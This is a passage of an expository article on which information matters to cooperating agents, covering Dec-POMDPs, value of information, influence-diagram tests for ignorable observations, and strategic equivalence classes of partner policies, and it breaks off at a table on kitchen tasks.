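# Strategically relevant and irrelevant information among cooperating agents

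## What it means for information to matter to a cooperating agent

Cooperating agents are people, robots or programs that pursue one goal while each chooses its own actions. An agent's observations before it acts may include sensor readings, messages from its teammates and a memory of what those teammates did last time. It takes in far more than it needs, because many of these observations cannot change what it ought to do. To drive safely, for example, a driver has to know which side of the road the other cars keep to, but not where they are going or whether they have manual gearboxes.

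*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a driver to distinguish strategically relevant from strategically irrelevant information. Information is strategically relevant if it can change which courses of action are best for the agent that has it, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper applies this distinction to what one agent knows about another, but it applies equally well to what an agent knows about the world. Applying the definition requires a model of the team, because whether an observation can change an agent's best course of action depends on what the other agents see and do.

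### A model of the team

In a common-payoff game, also called a team problem, all agents receive the same reward. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are playing one, because the sofa arrives intact for both of them or for neither. No agent has a motive to deceive another, so when a team does badly, the cause is something its members did not know or could not work out.

Most teams act more than once, and the standard model for that is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

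- a set of agents, each with its own list of possible actions;
- a set of states that the world can be in;
- the odds of each next state, which depend only on the present state and on what all the agents do (this is what "Markov" means);
- one reward function for everybody;
- the odds of each agent's observations.

At each step, every agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, the team collects its reward, and each agent receives an observation that the others may not share. Two paramedics working from opposite ends of a crashed coach are in this position. As *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out, each agent's decisions affect everyone, but each has only local information to go on.

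A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. "Take the bins out at nine unless my flatmate already has" is a policy. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given the other agents' policies. For example, driving on the left is a best response when everybody else drives on the left. If R(π₁, π₂) is the reward that two agents expect from following policies π₁ and π₂, the best responses to π₂, of which there may be several, are the policies π₁ that maximize R(π₁, π₂).

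An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. For example, drivers in a country can all keep left or all keep right, and both are equilibria. In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, since any change that helped one agent would raise the whole team's reward. But some equilibria are worse for everyone than the best joint policy. Two friends may meet every week in a dull café when both would prefer the one across the road, and neither gains by going there alone.

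### Knowing the world and knowing the partner

An agent may be ignorant of the state of the world (is there ice on the road?) or of its partner's policy (will the oncoming car keep left?). *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same distinction, between what a player knows about her physical environment and what she knows about the other players' behaviour. A better sensor helps an agent detect ice but does little to reveal the other driver's habits, which the agent has to learn from experience, agreement or law.

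Lauffer and colleagues represent an agent's knowledge of its partner as the set of policies the partner could be following, given what the agent knows. An agent that knows nothing about its partner has every possible policy in the set, and an agent that knows its partner perfectly has only one. Partial knowledge is usually enough, because the agent only needs to narrow the set until every remaining policy has the same best responses.

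The two kinds of knowledge also affect each other. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which a person and an AI assistant share a payoff but observe different things. The person wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is old or new. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether the code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 3 if old code runs on the old system and 5 if new code runs on the new system. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

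If the assistant always asks permission, the person learns nothing about the code, so she does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. She gives the same answers as before, but now they are always right, because being asked means that the code is new. She can infer this only if she knows the assistant's policy, which lets her treat its action as an observation of the world.

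### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the best expected payoff attainable with an observation minus the best attainable without it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define this value for a single decision by a single agent, crediting the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. They remove the link that carries the observation to the decision and recalculate the best expected payoff. If it does not drop, the observation was worth nothing for that decision.

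The value of information differs from its amount. Bertschinger and colleagues measure the amount as mutual information, which is how far an observation shifts an agent's beliefs on average. An observation can shift beliefs a great deal and still be worth nothing, and in a team this happens in a way that it cannot for a lone agent.

Someone tosses a fair coin, and two agents each name a side. Both earn 1 if both name the side that came up; otherwise both earn 0.

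| Who sees the coin | A best joint policy | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | Both always say heads | 1/2 |
| One agent | Both always say heads | 1/2 |
| Both agents | Both say what they see | 1 |

The surprising result is in the middle row. Suppose the agent that cannot see the coin says heads with probability p. It must use the same p whichever way the coin fell, so the pair can win at most a share p of the tosses that come up heads and a share 1 − p of those that come up tails. Overall, they can win at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ of the tosses, whatever the sighted agent does. The same calculation applies to the top row.

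So when only one agent sees the coin, it gains one bit of information about the only thing that is uncertain, but the team's payoff does not rise. If both agents see the coin, the payoff rises by 1/2. It also rises by 1/2 if only one agent sees the coin but can tell its partner the result, although the message contains nothing new to the sender. If both agents see the coin but one says heads every time out of habit, the other's view again adds nothing to the payoff.

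Relevance is a property of the team's whole information structure, meaning who observes what and how those observations are related, so inspecting one agent's sensor cannot reveal it. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) accordingly compare whole structures in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, and rank one structure above another when the highest payoff it allows is at least as large.

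### Why free information cannot hurt a team

Extra information cannot lower the best payoff a team can achieve, though it may not raise it. Let Π be the set of joint policies available to the team before the extra information arrives, and Π′ the set available afterwards. For any policy π in Π, there is a policy π′ in Π′ under which every agent uses only its old observations and acts as π prescribes. Because the extra information changes neither the rewards nor the way the world moves, π′ yields the same payoff as π. The best payoff over Π′ is therefore at least the best payoff over Π.

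Garber and colleagues use the same step to prove that adding possible messages never lowers the best payoff, since any plan that used the smaller set is still available. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) extend the idea beyond pure teams in *Positive value of information in games*. When a game has a single outcome that is best for every player, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more.

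"Extra" has to be read strictly here. Noise added separately to each agent's observation cannot help a team, but Garber and colleagues warn that noise applied to the observations jointly can raise the payoff. Suppose only one agent sees the coin, and a device replaces the other's blank observation with a copy of what the first agent saw. A formal definition that allows any joint scrambling would treat this as merely degrading the original pair of observations, but the blind agent now learns how the coin landed, and the payoff rises from 1/2 to 1.

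The proof also rests on three assumptions, and real teams often break them.

It assumes that the team finds its best joint policy, which is a demanding assumption. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result either. Two agents that both see the coin and both name the wrong side every time earn 0, and neither can earn more by changing only its own policy.

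A team that falls short of its best joint policy can lose by learning more. Suppose two friends meet every Saturday and cannot phone each other. Meeting at the café is worth 1 in any weather, meeting in the park is worth 1.5 in sunshine and nothing in rain, and missing each other is worth nothing. Half of all Saturdays are sunny, so they settle on the café and earn 1. If one of them then starts reading the weather forecast, thinks only about the weather, and goes to the park whenever it will be sunny, they miss each other half the time and their average falls to 1/2. They would still earn 1 if she went to the café regardless. Garber and colleagues prove similarly that in some games, better information for the person lowers the shared payoff if she decides from her own observation alone and infers nothing from what the assistant does.

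It assumes that processing information takes no time or effort. An agent that must read two hundred messages to find the one that matters has less time left to act on it, and even ignoring a message takes effort if the agent first has to learn that it is safe to ignore.

Information can hurt cooperating agents if an adversary can read or alter it. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both correctly name the side a coin landed on, and 0 otherwise. If one agent sees the coin and tells the other, they earn 1. If an adversary reverses every message, they always name opposite sides and earn 0, less than the 1/2 they could expect without messages. They could avoid this loss by ignoring the messages, but only if they suspect the forgery. An adversary can also do harm just by reading messages. A couple benefits from texting each other their holiday dates, unless a burglar sees the texts.

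Where interests conflict, more information can hurt even players who reason perfectly. Better public information can leave people who share risks worse off, since nobody will insure a house that everyone knows is about to burn. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) derive in *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly* conditions under which public information has a positive value in a market with two competing firms, and others under which its value is negative. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) showed in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* how an outsider can manipulate a game by choosing what to tell the players. The harm often comes from how others react to a player's being informed. In an example that Bertschinger and colleagues discuss, a firm that can see its rival's output before setting its own earns less than if it could not, because the rival knows it is being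 watched and commits to a high output first. Neyman (1991) objects in *The Positive Value of Information* that such comparisons are between two different games, and that within one larger game containing both, the better-informed player cannot end up worse off. That seems right, but a firm whose rival knows it is watching still earns less.

Three things determine whether a piece of information helps or harms cooperating agents, such as cooks in a simulated kitchen, robots that exchange messages, or language models that hold private data. The first is what each agent can ignore. A graph of which variables influence which sometimes shows this without any calculation, and a partner's policy matters only as far as it changes the agent's best response. The second is who else can read or write to the channel through which the information reaches an agent. The third is how sharing the information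 changes what the team can achieve and what its members will actually do.

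## Observations that can be dropped from a game: the film star and the robot

An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before acting has 1,024 situations to plan for, and each further observation doubles that number. It could plan for far fewer if it knew which observations cannot improve its choice. Computer scientists already had ways to find these for a single decision maker. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller 2008, written in 2002) extended the search to several agents. This is harder because an observation with no bearing on an agent's payoff can still help it predict another agent who acts on that observation.

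In the first example, a film star and a robot that is a fan of the star each choose between two restaurants. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, but the star finds the robot disconcerting and wants to eat elsewhere. They choose at the same time, and beforehand both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, although neither cares about signs. The star and the robot are opponents, but the method makes no assumption about whether the agents' payoffs agree, so it also applies to teams.

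### Drawing a game as a graph

The method works on a multi-agent influence diagram, a way of drawing games that the same two researchers had proposed a year earlier: Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Arrows join three kinds of node:

- a chance node is something that nobody chooses, such as which sign is prettier;
- a decision node is a choice that belongs to one agent;
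- a utility node is a payoff, or part of a payoff, that belongs to one agent.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the agent sees the earlier node before choosing. In the film star's game, information edges run from the sign to both choices, and ordinary arrows run from both choices to both utilities. No arrow joins the two choices, because neither diner sees where the other is going.

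The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. The probabilities and payoffs are specified separately, so anything that follows from the graph alone is true whatever their values. An agent's policy consists of one decision rule for each of its decisions.

### What one variable reveals about another

An observation can be useful only if it carries information about something the agent cares about. A graph test called d-separation determines this by tracing every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checking whether each path is open or closed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the three patterns that can occur along a path and illustrates them with examples of a fitness tracker and a burglar alarm.

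- **Chain (A → B → C).** Physical activity raises a step count, and the tracker estimates walking distance from the step count. Anyone who knows the step count learns nothing more about activity from the estimate. A chain is open until the middle variable is known.
- **Fork (A ← B → C).** Physical activity produces both a high step count and dirty gym clothes. The clothes are a clue to the step count, but not for someone who already knows how active the person was. A fork, too, is open until the middle variable is known.
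- **Collider (A → B ← C).** A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A collider is closed until the middle variable is known, or something that follows from it, such as a call from the security company.

A path is closed if any point along it is closed. If all the paths between two variables are closed, the variables are d-separated, and learning one gives no information about the other, whatever the probabilities are. If at least one path is open, then for some probabilities learning one variable does give information about the other.

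### The test for an ignorable observation

Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable at a decision if the agent always has a best decision rule that doesn't use it, whatever the probabilities, the payoffs, and the rules for all the other decisions. Let D be the decision, X the observation, and U the agent's own utilities downstream of D, which are the only ones D can affect. Milch and Koller prove that X is ignorable at D if and only if X is d-separated from U, given D and everything else the agent sees at D. A computer can check this in one pass by following the open paths from U.

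One path runs from the sign through the robot's choice to the film star's utility. This path is a chain, and the star cannot see the robot's choice, so the path is open and the sign is not ignorable for the star's choice. For example, if the robot always goes to the restaurant with the prettier sign, a star who looks at the signs escapes every time, while one who does not escapes half the time. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the sign is not ignorable for the robot's choice either.

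Yet each agent has a reason to look at the sign only because the other might. If the robot cannot see the sign, the path through its choice disappears, and the star has nothing to learn from the sign. They can therefore drop the observation, but only if both do.

### Pruning from the full graph and building up from nothing

Removing information edges makes a game smaller, but it could also change the equilibria. An agent with no reason to change its policy in an equilibrium of the smaller game might have one after regaining a missing observation. Milch and Koller therefore call a reduction safe if every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original, for all possible probabilities and payoffs.

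Dropping only the star's observation of the signs is an unsafe reduction. If he chooses a restaurant by tossing a coin, the robot does equally well at either one, so going to the one with the prettier sign is a best response. Because the star can't see the signs, he considers the robot equally likely to be at either restaurant, so tossing a coin is a best response for him too. These policies form an equilibrium in the reduced game but not in the original, where the star can see the signs and always escape the robot by picking the restaurant with the uglier one.

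Edge removal is the older procedure, taken over from work on single decision makers:

1. Choose a decision and delete every information edge into it that the test finds ignorable.
2. Do the same at the next decision, using the graph as it now stands.
3. Keep going round until a full round deletes nothing.

In the film star's game, this procedure stops at once with both edges in place. Edge addition, which Milch and Koller devised, works from the other end:

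1. Delete every information edge in the game.
2. Choose a decision and put back all its original information edges at once, leaving the other decisions as they are.
3. Test the restored edges and delete the ignorable ones again.
4. Keep going round until a full round restores nothing.

The procedure now drops both diners' observations of the sign. When it restores the star's view of the sign, the robot still has none, so the star's edge is ignorable and the procedure deletes it again. It deletes the robot's edge for the same reason. The reduction is safe because the smaller game and the full game have the same single equilibrium, in which each diner picks a restaurant at random with equal odds.

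Some reductions are stable under both procedures, with no edge left to delete and none worth restoring. Milch and Koller prove that edge removal produces the largest of these reductions and edge addition the smallest. The two are the same unless the game contains a loop of decisions, where an agent can optimise each decision only by knowing the rule used at another. There is no such loop for a single agent with a good enough memory, which explains why edge addition was unnecessary in the older literature.

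### What the pruning saves

Dropping irrelevant observations can simplify a game enormously. In a second example, a road is being built from north to south, with a plot of land on each side in every row. When the road reaches a plot, its owner builds a factory, a shopping mall or houses. The owner's payoff depends on that building, on what the land is suitable for, and on what stands directly north, directly south and across the road. Only the owner knows what the land is suitable for. Owners can see everything already built to their north, on both sides of the road, but not what their neighbour across the road is about to build.

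An owner in row k sees 2(k − 1) buildings and the suitability of one plot. Each of these 2k − 1 observations has three possible values, so the owner has 3^(2k−1) situations to plan for. That makes 243 in row 3 and about 1.16 billion in row 10.

Edge removal does not help, because each owner wants to predict the neighbour across the road, who sees the same buildings. Neither can ignore a distant factory while the other might be reacting to it. Edge addition avoids this problem. In the first round, the western owner in row 2 regains sight of the building directly to the north, because it affects that owner's payoff. The western owner does not regain sight of the north-eastern building, because it matters only to the eastern neighbour, who cannot see it yet. The eastern neighbour then regains sight of both buildings in row 1, one because it affects the payoff and the other because it helps to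 predict what the western owner will build. In the second round, the western owner regains sight of the north-eastern building, because it now helps to predict what the eastern neighbour will build. The third round restores no further observations.

Every owner ends up with at most three observations: the two buildings in the row just to the north and the suitability of the plot. Each owner therefore faces at most 27 situations, however long the road. The procedure never restores a building two rows away, because an owner can get all the useful information from the nearer row. This depends on restoring all of a decision's edges together, since a building two rows away would be informative to an owner who could see nothing nearer.

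The same game has other stable reductions. In one, both owners in row 3 ignore the western building in row 1 but watch the eastern one. Each has a reason to watch it only because the other does.

### Why the agents must remember enough

Edge addition handles one decision at a time, which is not enough for a forgetful agent. Suppose the film star must also choose a restaurant a week later. He still mainly wants to avoid the robot on the first night, but he gets some pleasure from going to the same restaurant both times. By the second night he has forgotten where he went. On both nights he knows which restaurant sponsored this year's winning youth baseball team, but the robot does not. Each restaurant is equally likely to have been the sponsor.

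Edge addition drops the sponsorship from both of the film star's decisions. Using it on only one night would gain him nothing, because his two choices would still be unrelated. In the smaller game, he picks at random each night. If avoiding the robot is worth 1 and consistency 0.2, he expects 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In the original game, he could go to the sponsor's restaurant on both nights. The robot still could not predict him, but he would always be consistent and would expect 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore not an equilibrium of the original, so the reduction is unsafe.

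Milch and Koller rule out such cases by requiring sufficient recall, which means that an agent's own decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each does not depend on the rule for any earlier one. The star's decisions have no such order, because the best rule for each depends on the rule for the other. If he could remember his first choice, he would not need to know the rule that produced it, and the condition would hold. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always has sufficient recall.

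With sufficient recall, both procedures are safe. If they were not, some agent could gain in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the smaller one. Because the agent's decisions can be put in order, it can find its best deviation by optimising them one at a time, starting from the last. For each decision, the test guarantees that some optimal rule does not use the dropped observations. The agent could therefore make the same deviation in the smaller game, which contradicts the assumption that no agent could gain by deviating there.

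Without sufficient recall, a game may have no equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who plays a coin-matching game against Alice and must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day. He forfeits if the two moves differ, and he cannot remember what he submitted. If he always makes the same move, Alice exploits it, and if he randomises twice, he often forfeits. He can avoid both problems only by randomising once at the start and sticking to the result.

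Fox and colleagues point out that teams have the same trouble, since a team whose members cannot fully communicate resembles one player with a bad memory. Suppose we replace the forgetful star with two teammates who choose one restaurant each and cannot talk. Each makes a single decision and so has sufficient recall, which makes dropping the sponsorship safe in Milch and Koller's sense. Safety in this sense only rules out a profitable change by one agent at a time. Neither teammate can gain by being the only one to use the sponsorship, but both would do better if they used it together.

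### The equilibrium that pruning loses

Even a safe reduction can discard the best equilibrium. In another version of the story, the star no longer minds the robot and wants the better food. He does not know which restaurant has it, but the robot does. The robot's only goal is still to eat where the star eats. The robot now chooses first, and the star sees where it goes. Both can still see the signs.

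Suppose each restaurant is equally likely to have the better food. The star earns 1 for eating at the better restaurant, and the robot earns 1 for eating with the star. If the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows it, both earn 1, the most either can get.

Edge removal begins with the robot's choice, where only the robot's own utility matters. That utility depends on where the robot and the star eat, not on the food. Every path from the food to that utility is closed, so the procedure deletes the robot's view of the food. The star now has nothing to learn from the robot's choice or the signs, so the procedure deletes the star's view of both. On the second round, it deletes the robot's view of the signs.

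With no observations left, the equilibrium in which both were sure of earning 1 no longer exists. The star picks blindly and earns 1/2, while the robot earns between 1/2 and 1, depending on how predictable the star is. In the best remaining equilibrium, the star always goes to the same restaurant and the robot goes there too, so the star earns 1/2 and the robot earns 1. Edge addition gives the same result.

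This happens because of how "ignorable" is defined. As long as the star follows the robot everywhere, the robot earns 1 wherever it goes, so it gains nothing from knowing about the food. But if the robot stopped using that knowledge, the star would have no reason to follow it. Milch and Koller suggest asking instead whether *anyone* would care if the robot ignored the food, and leave formally defining such a test to future work.

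### The same dinner with a shared payoff

In a team, the robot would care about the star's meal. Milch and Koller do not examine this case, so the analysis here applies their two procedures to a common-payoff version of the game.

Suppose first that both agents earn 1 if the star eats at the better restaurant and 0 otherwise, regardless of where the robot eats. Edge removal now keeps the robot's view of the food, because an arrow runs directly from the food to a payoff that the robot shares and can affect by guiding the star. It also keeps the star's view of the robot. It even keeps the signs, because the agents could use them in a code. The robot might go to the better restaurant when the left-hand sign is prettier and to the worse one otherwise, and the star would then need to see the signs to work out which restaurant is better.

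Removing the edges for ignorable observations never lowers the best payoff available to a team. If the team follows a best joint policy for the full game, an agent with an ignorable observation at some decision can switch to a rule that doesn't use it and earn at least as much, while the other agents keep their policies. Since all agents receive the same payoff, the team also earns at least as much, so the new joint policy is also a best one. It is available in the smaller game because it doesn't use the removed observation. The same argument applies to each further deletion.

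Edge addition does not guarantee this. It starts from a game in which the robot cannot see the food and the star cannot see the robot. If only the robot's view of the food is restored, the star still cannot see the robot, so the robot's choice cannot affect the payoff and the observation is ignorable. If only the star's view of the robot is restored, the robot still knows nothing about the food, so watching it is useless. The procedure therefore stops without adding any edges, and the team earns 1/2 instead of the possible 1. The result is an equilibrium because neither agent can improve it alone.

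The loss disappears if the robot's choice of restaurant matters too. Suppose that both earn 1 only when they eat together at the better restaurant. Because the robot's choice now affects the payoff directly, edge addition restores both the robot's observation of the food and the star's observation of the robot, and leaves out only the signs.

| What the agents are paid for | Best equilibrium in the full game | After edge removal | After edge addition |
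|---|---|---|---|
| The star for his meal, the robot for company | Star 1, robot 1 | Star 1/2, robot 1 | Star 1/2, robot 1 |
| Both for the star's meal | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both for eating together at the better restaurant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row's version of the game, the robot's choice is purely a message, because it affects the payoff only through an agent that sees it. Adding edges one at a time to an empty graph will never restore such a message. The message helps only if the sender has something to report and another agent sees it, so neither the sender's edge nor the listener's improves the payoff alone. A designer who wants to simplify a team that communicates should therefore start from the full graph and remove edges, or at least restore the sender's and the listener's edges together.

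### When one decision depends on another

Koller and Milch had already used d-separation to study a related question, whether an agent needs to know another agent's decision rule. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the rule at the second can make an optimal rule at the first suboptimal. They developed the idea in the 2001 paper and in a journal article with the same title, Koller and Milch (2003).

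In their example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling one before she can decide whether the poison is worthwhile. Bob doesn't need to know her rule, because he can see the tree's condition and the cause doesn't affect his decision.

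S-reachability is a graph test for whether another agent's decision rule can matter to an agent's own decision. It adds an imaginary parent to the other agent's decision to represent the choice of rule. The rule may matter if, given the first agent's decision and what that agent sees when making it, an open path leads from this parent to the utilities the decision can affect. Otherwise it cannot matter. Everitt and colleagues observe that this amounts to asking whether the first agent would benefit from observing the other's policy.

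Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, but the person whose AI assistant asked permission to run code had to know the assistant's policy to learn anything from being asked. Similarly, in a card game that Koller and Milch describe, one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player, who sees only the bet, must know the first player's policy to learn anything about the card. In the graph, the bet is a collider between the card and the imaginary parent, so observing it opens the path between them.

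A relevance graph has an arrow for every such dependence and shows the order in which to solve a game. In the road game, an owner's decision relies on the plot across the road and the plot directly to the south, but not on those to the north, which the owner can see. The game therefore splits into pairs of facing plots that a computer can solve row by row from the southern end. Koller and Milch tried this on the version in which owners see only the row just north of them. With 34 owners, the full game tree has 3^68 end points, and their program found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes. Edge addition turns the harder version, in which owners see farther north, into this one.

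Later researchers have put the same tools to other uses. Everitt and colleagues ask which variables an agent would like to observe, including ones it cannot see. They consider two imaginary universities that both see which department each applicant chose. The first uses this information only to admit the right number of students to each department, and has no incentive to learn an applicant's gender. The second secretly wants to skew the balance between men and women, so gender is connected to its goal, and it may be using the choice of department as a proxy for gender. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extends s-reachability from decisions to chance and utility nodes, to show which probabilities and payoffs an agent has to know. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance graphs to compare ways of steering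 a group of learning agents, such as signalling all of them or intervening on only one.

### Payoff-relevant history

Economists reached a similar idea without graphs. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) study games played over time in which every player sees all past actions, and ask how much of the past a player needs to take into account. They sort the possible histories into groups. A grouping is consistent if each player ranks their options the same way after every history in a group, provided that the other players treat histories in the same group alike. The payoff-relevant history is the group that the actual history falls into under the coarsest consistent grouping.

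They prove there is only one coarsest grouping. When the other players react to fewer details of the past, no player needs to track more details than before, so any two consistent groupings can be merged into one that is at least as coarse as either.

This definition excludes what Maskin and Tirole call "bootstrapping", where each player reacts to something only because the others do. Examples are the prettier sign and the distant building that two neighbours each watch only because the other does. Edge addition also excludes such cases, because it depends on what an agent would want to know if the others were not reacting to it. Everitt and colleagues think that the equilibria of a pruned graph are probably the ones Maskin and Tirole describe, but they do not prove it. Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction mainly for its simplicity, and say that bootstrapping is interesting too. A team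 that relies on messages can earn 1 with bootstrapping but only 1/2 without it.

### What a graph leaves out

If the test finds that an observation can be ignored at a decision, it can be ignored for every set of numbers. Otherwise, the observation might still be useless in a particular game, because the graph doesn't show how large an effect is. Suppose the robot goes to the restaurant with the prettier sign 51% of the time. By looking at the signs, the star raises his chance of escape from 50% to 51%. If the robot always goes there, he raises it from 50% to 100%. The graph is the same in both cases, so the test gives the same result. To judge whether the observation is worth the trouble, we need its value, which depends on the numbers.

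Maskin and Tirole's definition also treats histories as either relevant or irrelevant, with no degrees in between, so the slightest change to the payoffs can make an irrelevant detail relevant. However, they show that in most games a small change to the payoffs leaves an equilibrium close to the original one, in which the newly relevant details only slightly influence behaviour.

The graph test can also keep an observation that gives nobody a reason to act differently. Suppose a chance event that everyone can see doubles all payoffs. An arrow runs from this event to every utility, so the graph test keeps the observation. Maskin and Tirole's definition drops it, because doubling all of a player's payoffs does not change how the player ranks the options.

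Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graph tests can overstate what an agent has a reason to observe. They are partly reassured by a 1995 theorem of Christopher Meek, which shows that two variables with an open path between them are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives. That expectation seems too hopeful, because an observation can be informative without ever changing a decision. A commuter who takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain exceeds 50% gains nothing from a forecast that only moves that chance between 10% and 30%. The same is true for slightly different percentages, so such cases are not rare coincidences.

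Finally, a graph has the same arrows whatever happens, but in life one event often determines whether another matters. If one of the two restaurants is closed, both diners will end up at the other, and nothing else they see that evening can affect where they eat. Everitt and colleagues recommend decision trees and game trees for such cases. A tree can have a separate branch for the night when a restaurant is closed, but it is much larger than a graph.

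## What a cook needs to know about the other cook

An agent also has to decide how much to find out about its partner, and here too most details make no difference. A cook going to fetch a tomato needs to know whether the other cook is also fetching one, but not which hand he will carry it in.

Lauffer and colleagues define exactly how much a cooperating agent needs to know about its partner's policy, and give an algorithm to compute it. They apply the algorithm to a simulated kitchen, where two cooks sometimes have to agree on a plan in advance and sometimes need to know nothing about each other.

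### Strategic ambiguity

Lauffer and colleagues define the set of policies that a partner could still be following as strategically unambiguous if every policy in it has the same best responses, and as strategically ambiguous otherwise. For a driver, the set is ambiguous until she learns which side of the road other cars drive on.

An agent with an unambiguous set may still know more than it needs to. Learning about the other cars' gearboxes shrinks the driver's set but doesn't change her best responses. An unambiguous set contains no irrelevant information if adding any other policy to it would make it ambiguous, because the agent would then no longer be sure of its best responses.

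Two partner policies are strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. This relation sorts the partner's policies into strategic equivalence classes. If BR(π) is the set of best responses to a partner policy π, then each class is the preimage of some set A, meaning all the policies π for which BR(π) = A.

The paper's first theorem is that the unambiguous sets with no irrelevant information are exactly these classes. The proof has two halves:

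- Take any class. All its members have the same best responses, so it is unambiguous. Every policy outside it has different best responses, so adding one would make it ambiguous. The class therefore contains no irrelevant information.
- Take any unambiguous set with no irrelevant information. All its members have the same best responses, A. If a policy outside the set also had the best responses A, adding it would leave the set unambiguous, which contradicts the assumption. The set therefore includes every policy with the best responses A, so it is a whole class.

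To be sure of all its best responses, an agent therefore needs to know which class its partner's policy belongs to, but nothing more about that policy. The proof does not assume that the agents have the same payoff, so the theorem also holds for opponents.

### Three classes in a small game

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game in which player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff shown.

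| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X plays A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **X plays B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Y plays D with probability d. X then expects a payoff of 1 − d from playing A and d from playing B. If d is below 1/2, the only best response is A. If d is above 1/2, the only best response is B. If d is exactly 1/2, then A, B and every random mixture of the two are equally good. Y's infinitely many policies therefore fall into three classes, and X needs to know only whether d is below, at or above 1/2. How often Y plays C rather than E makes no difference.

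Partners in the same class can still lead to different payoffs. X should play A whether d is 0.1 or 0.4, but earns 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also define a valued strategic equivalence relation, under which two partner policies are equivalent only if they have the same best responses and those responses earn the same payoff. The difference matters if X can first choose between playing and taking a guaranteed 0.7. X should play if d is 0.1 and take the 0.7 if d is 0.4.

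Game theorists also use "strategic equivalence" for a relation between games. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) adopts a definition in which two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only by an amount added to each player's payoff that depends only on the opponents' actions. The added amounts change the players' payoffs but not their best responses, because no player can affect the amount added to their own payoff.

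### Working backwards through a longer game

In a one-step game, a computer can find the classes by listing the partner's policies, working out the best responses to each, and grouping the policies that have the same best responses. Listing the policies soon becomes impractical in longer games, because each policy has to specify an action for everything that might happen.

Lauffer and colleagues avoid most of this work with a Bellman backup, a standard technique that starts at the last step of a problem and uses the results for each step to solve the one before. Their second theorem shows that the technique also works for equivalence classes. After a given history, two partner policies are equivalent in the valued sense if and only if:

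1. they give the agent the same best actions now, with the same expected value;
2. they remain equivalent after every observation that could follow one of those actions.

The algorithm first groups the partner's policies for the last step into classes. It then moves back one step and combines each action the partner could take at that step with the classes already found for later steps. It needs only one representative of each class, because all members have the same best responses and the same value. This produces a graph. Each node records a situation, what the partner does there, and the agent's best actions and their value, and links to the nodes that may follow.

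Suppose a partner has six possible actions, any of three situations could follow, and the partner again has six actions in each situation. The partner has 6 × 6³ = 1,296 policies for the two steps. If all that matters at the second step is whether the partner stands in the agent's way, the actions in each situation fall into two classes, so the algorithm compares only 6 × 2³ = 48 combinations. If every difference between partners mattered, it would have to compare all 1,296 policies.

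The algorithm also finds the best-response policies, so Lauffer and colleagues could compare it with a method that Szer and Charpillet published in 2006. They wrote both in Python with the same data structures and ran them on a kitchen task in which the cooks could not see each other. The older method failed to finish within 30 minutes for any task longer than two steps, while the new one could handle the seven steps needed to make a soup. But the new method's running time rises steeply with the number of steps, and the longest kitchen task in the paper has only 11. Lauffer and colleagues expect more complex problems to need approximate methods.

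### Two cooks in a kitchen

Overcooked is a simulated kitchen, based on a video game, that researchers use to test how well artificial agents work together. Two cooks move around a grid, fetch ingredients and put them into pots, and both receive the same reward. Lauffer and colleagues computed the classes for several small versions of Overcooked and for a simple signalling game.

| Task | Steps | Classes | What an agent needs to know |
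|---|---|---|---|
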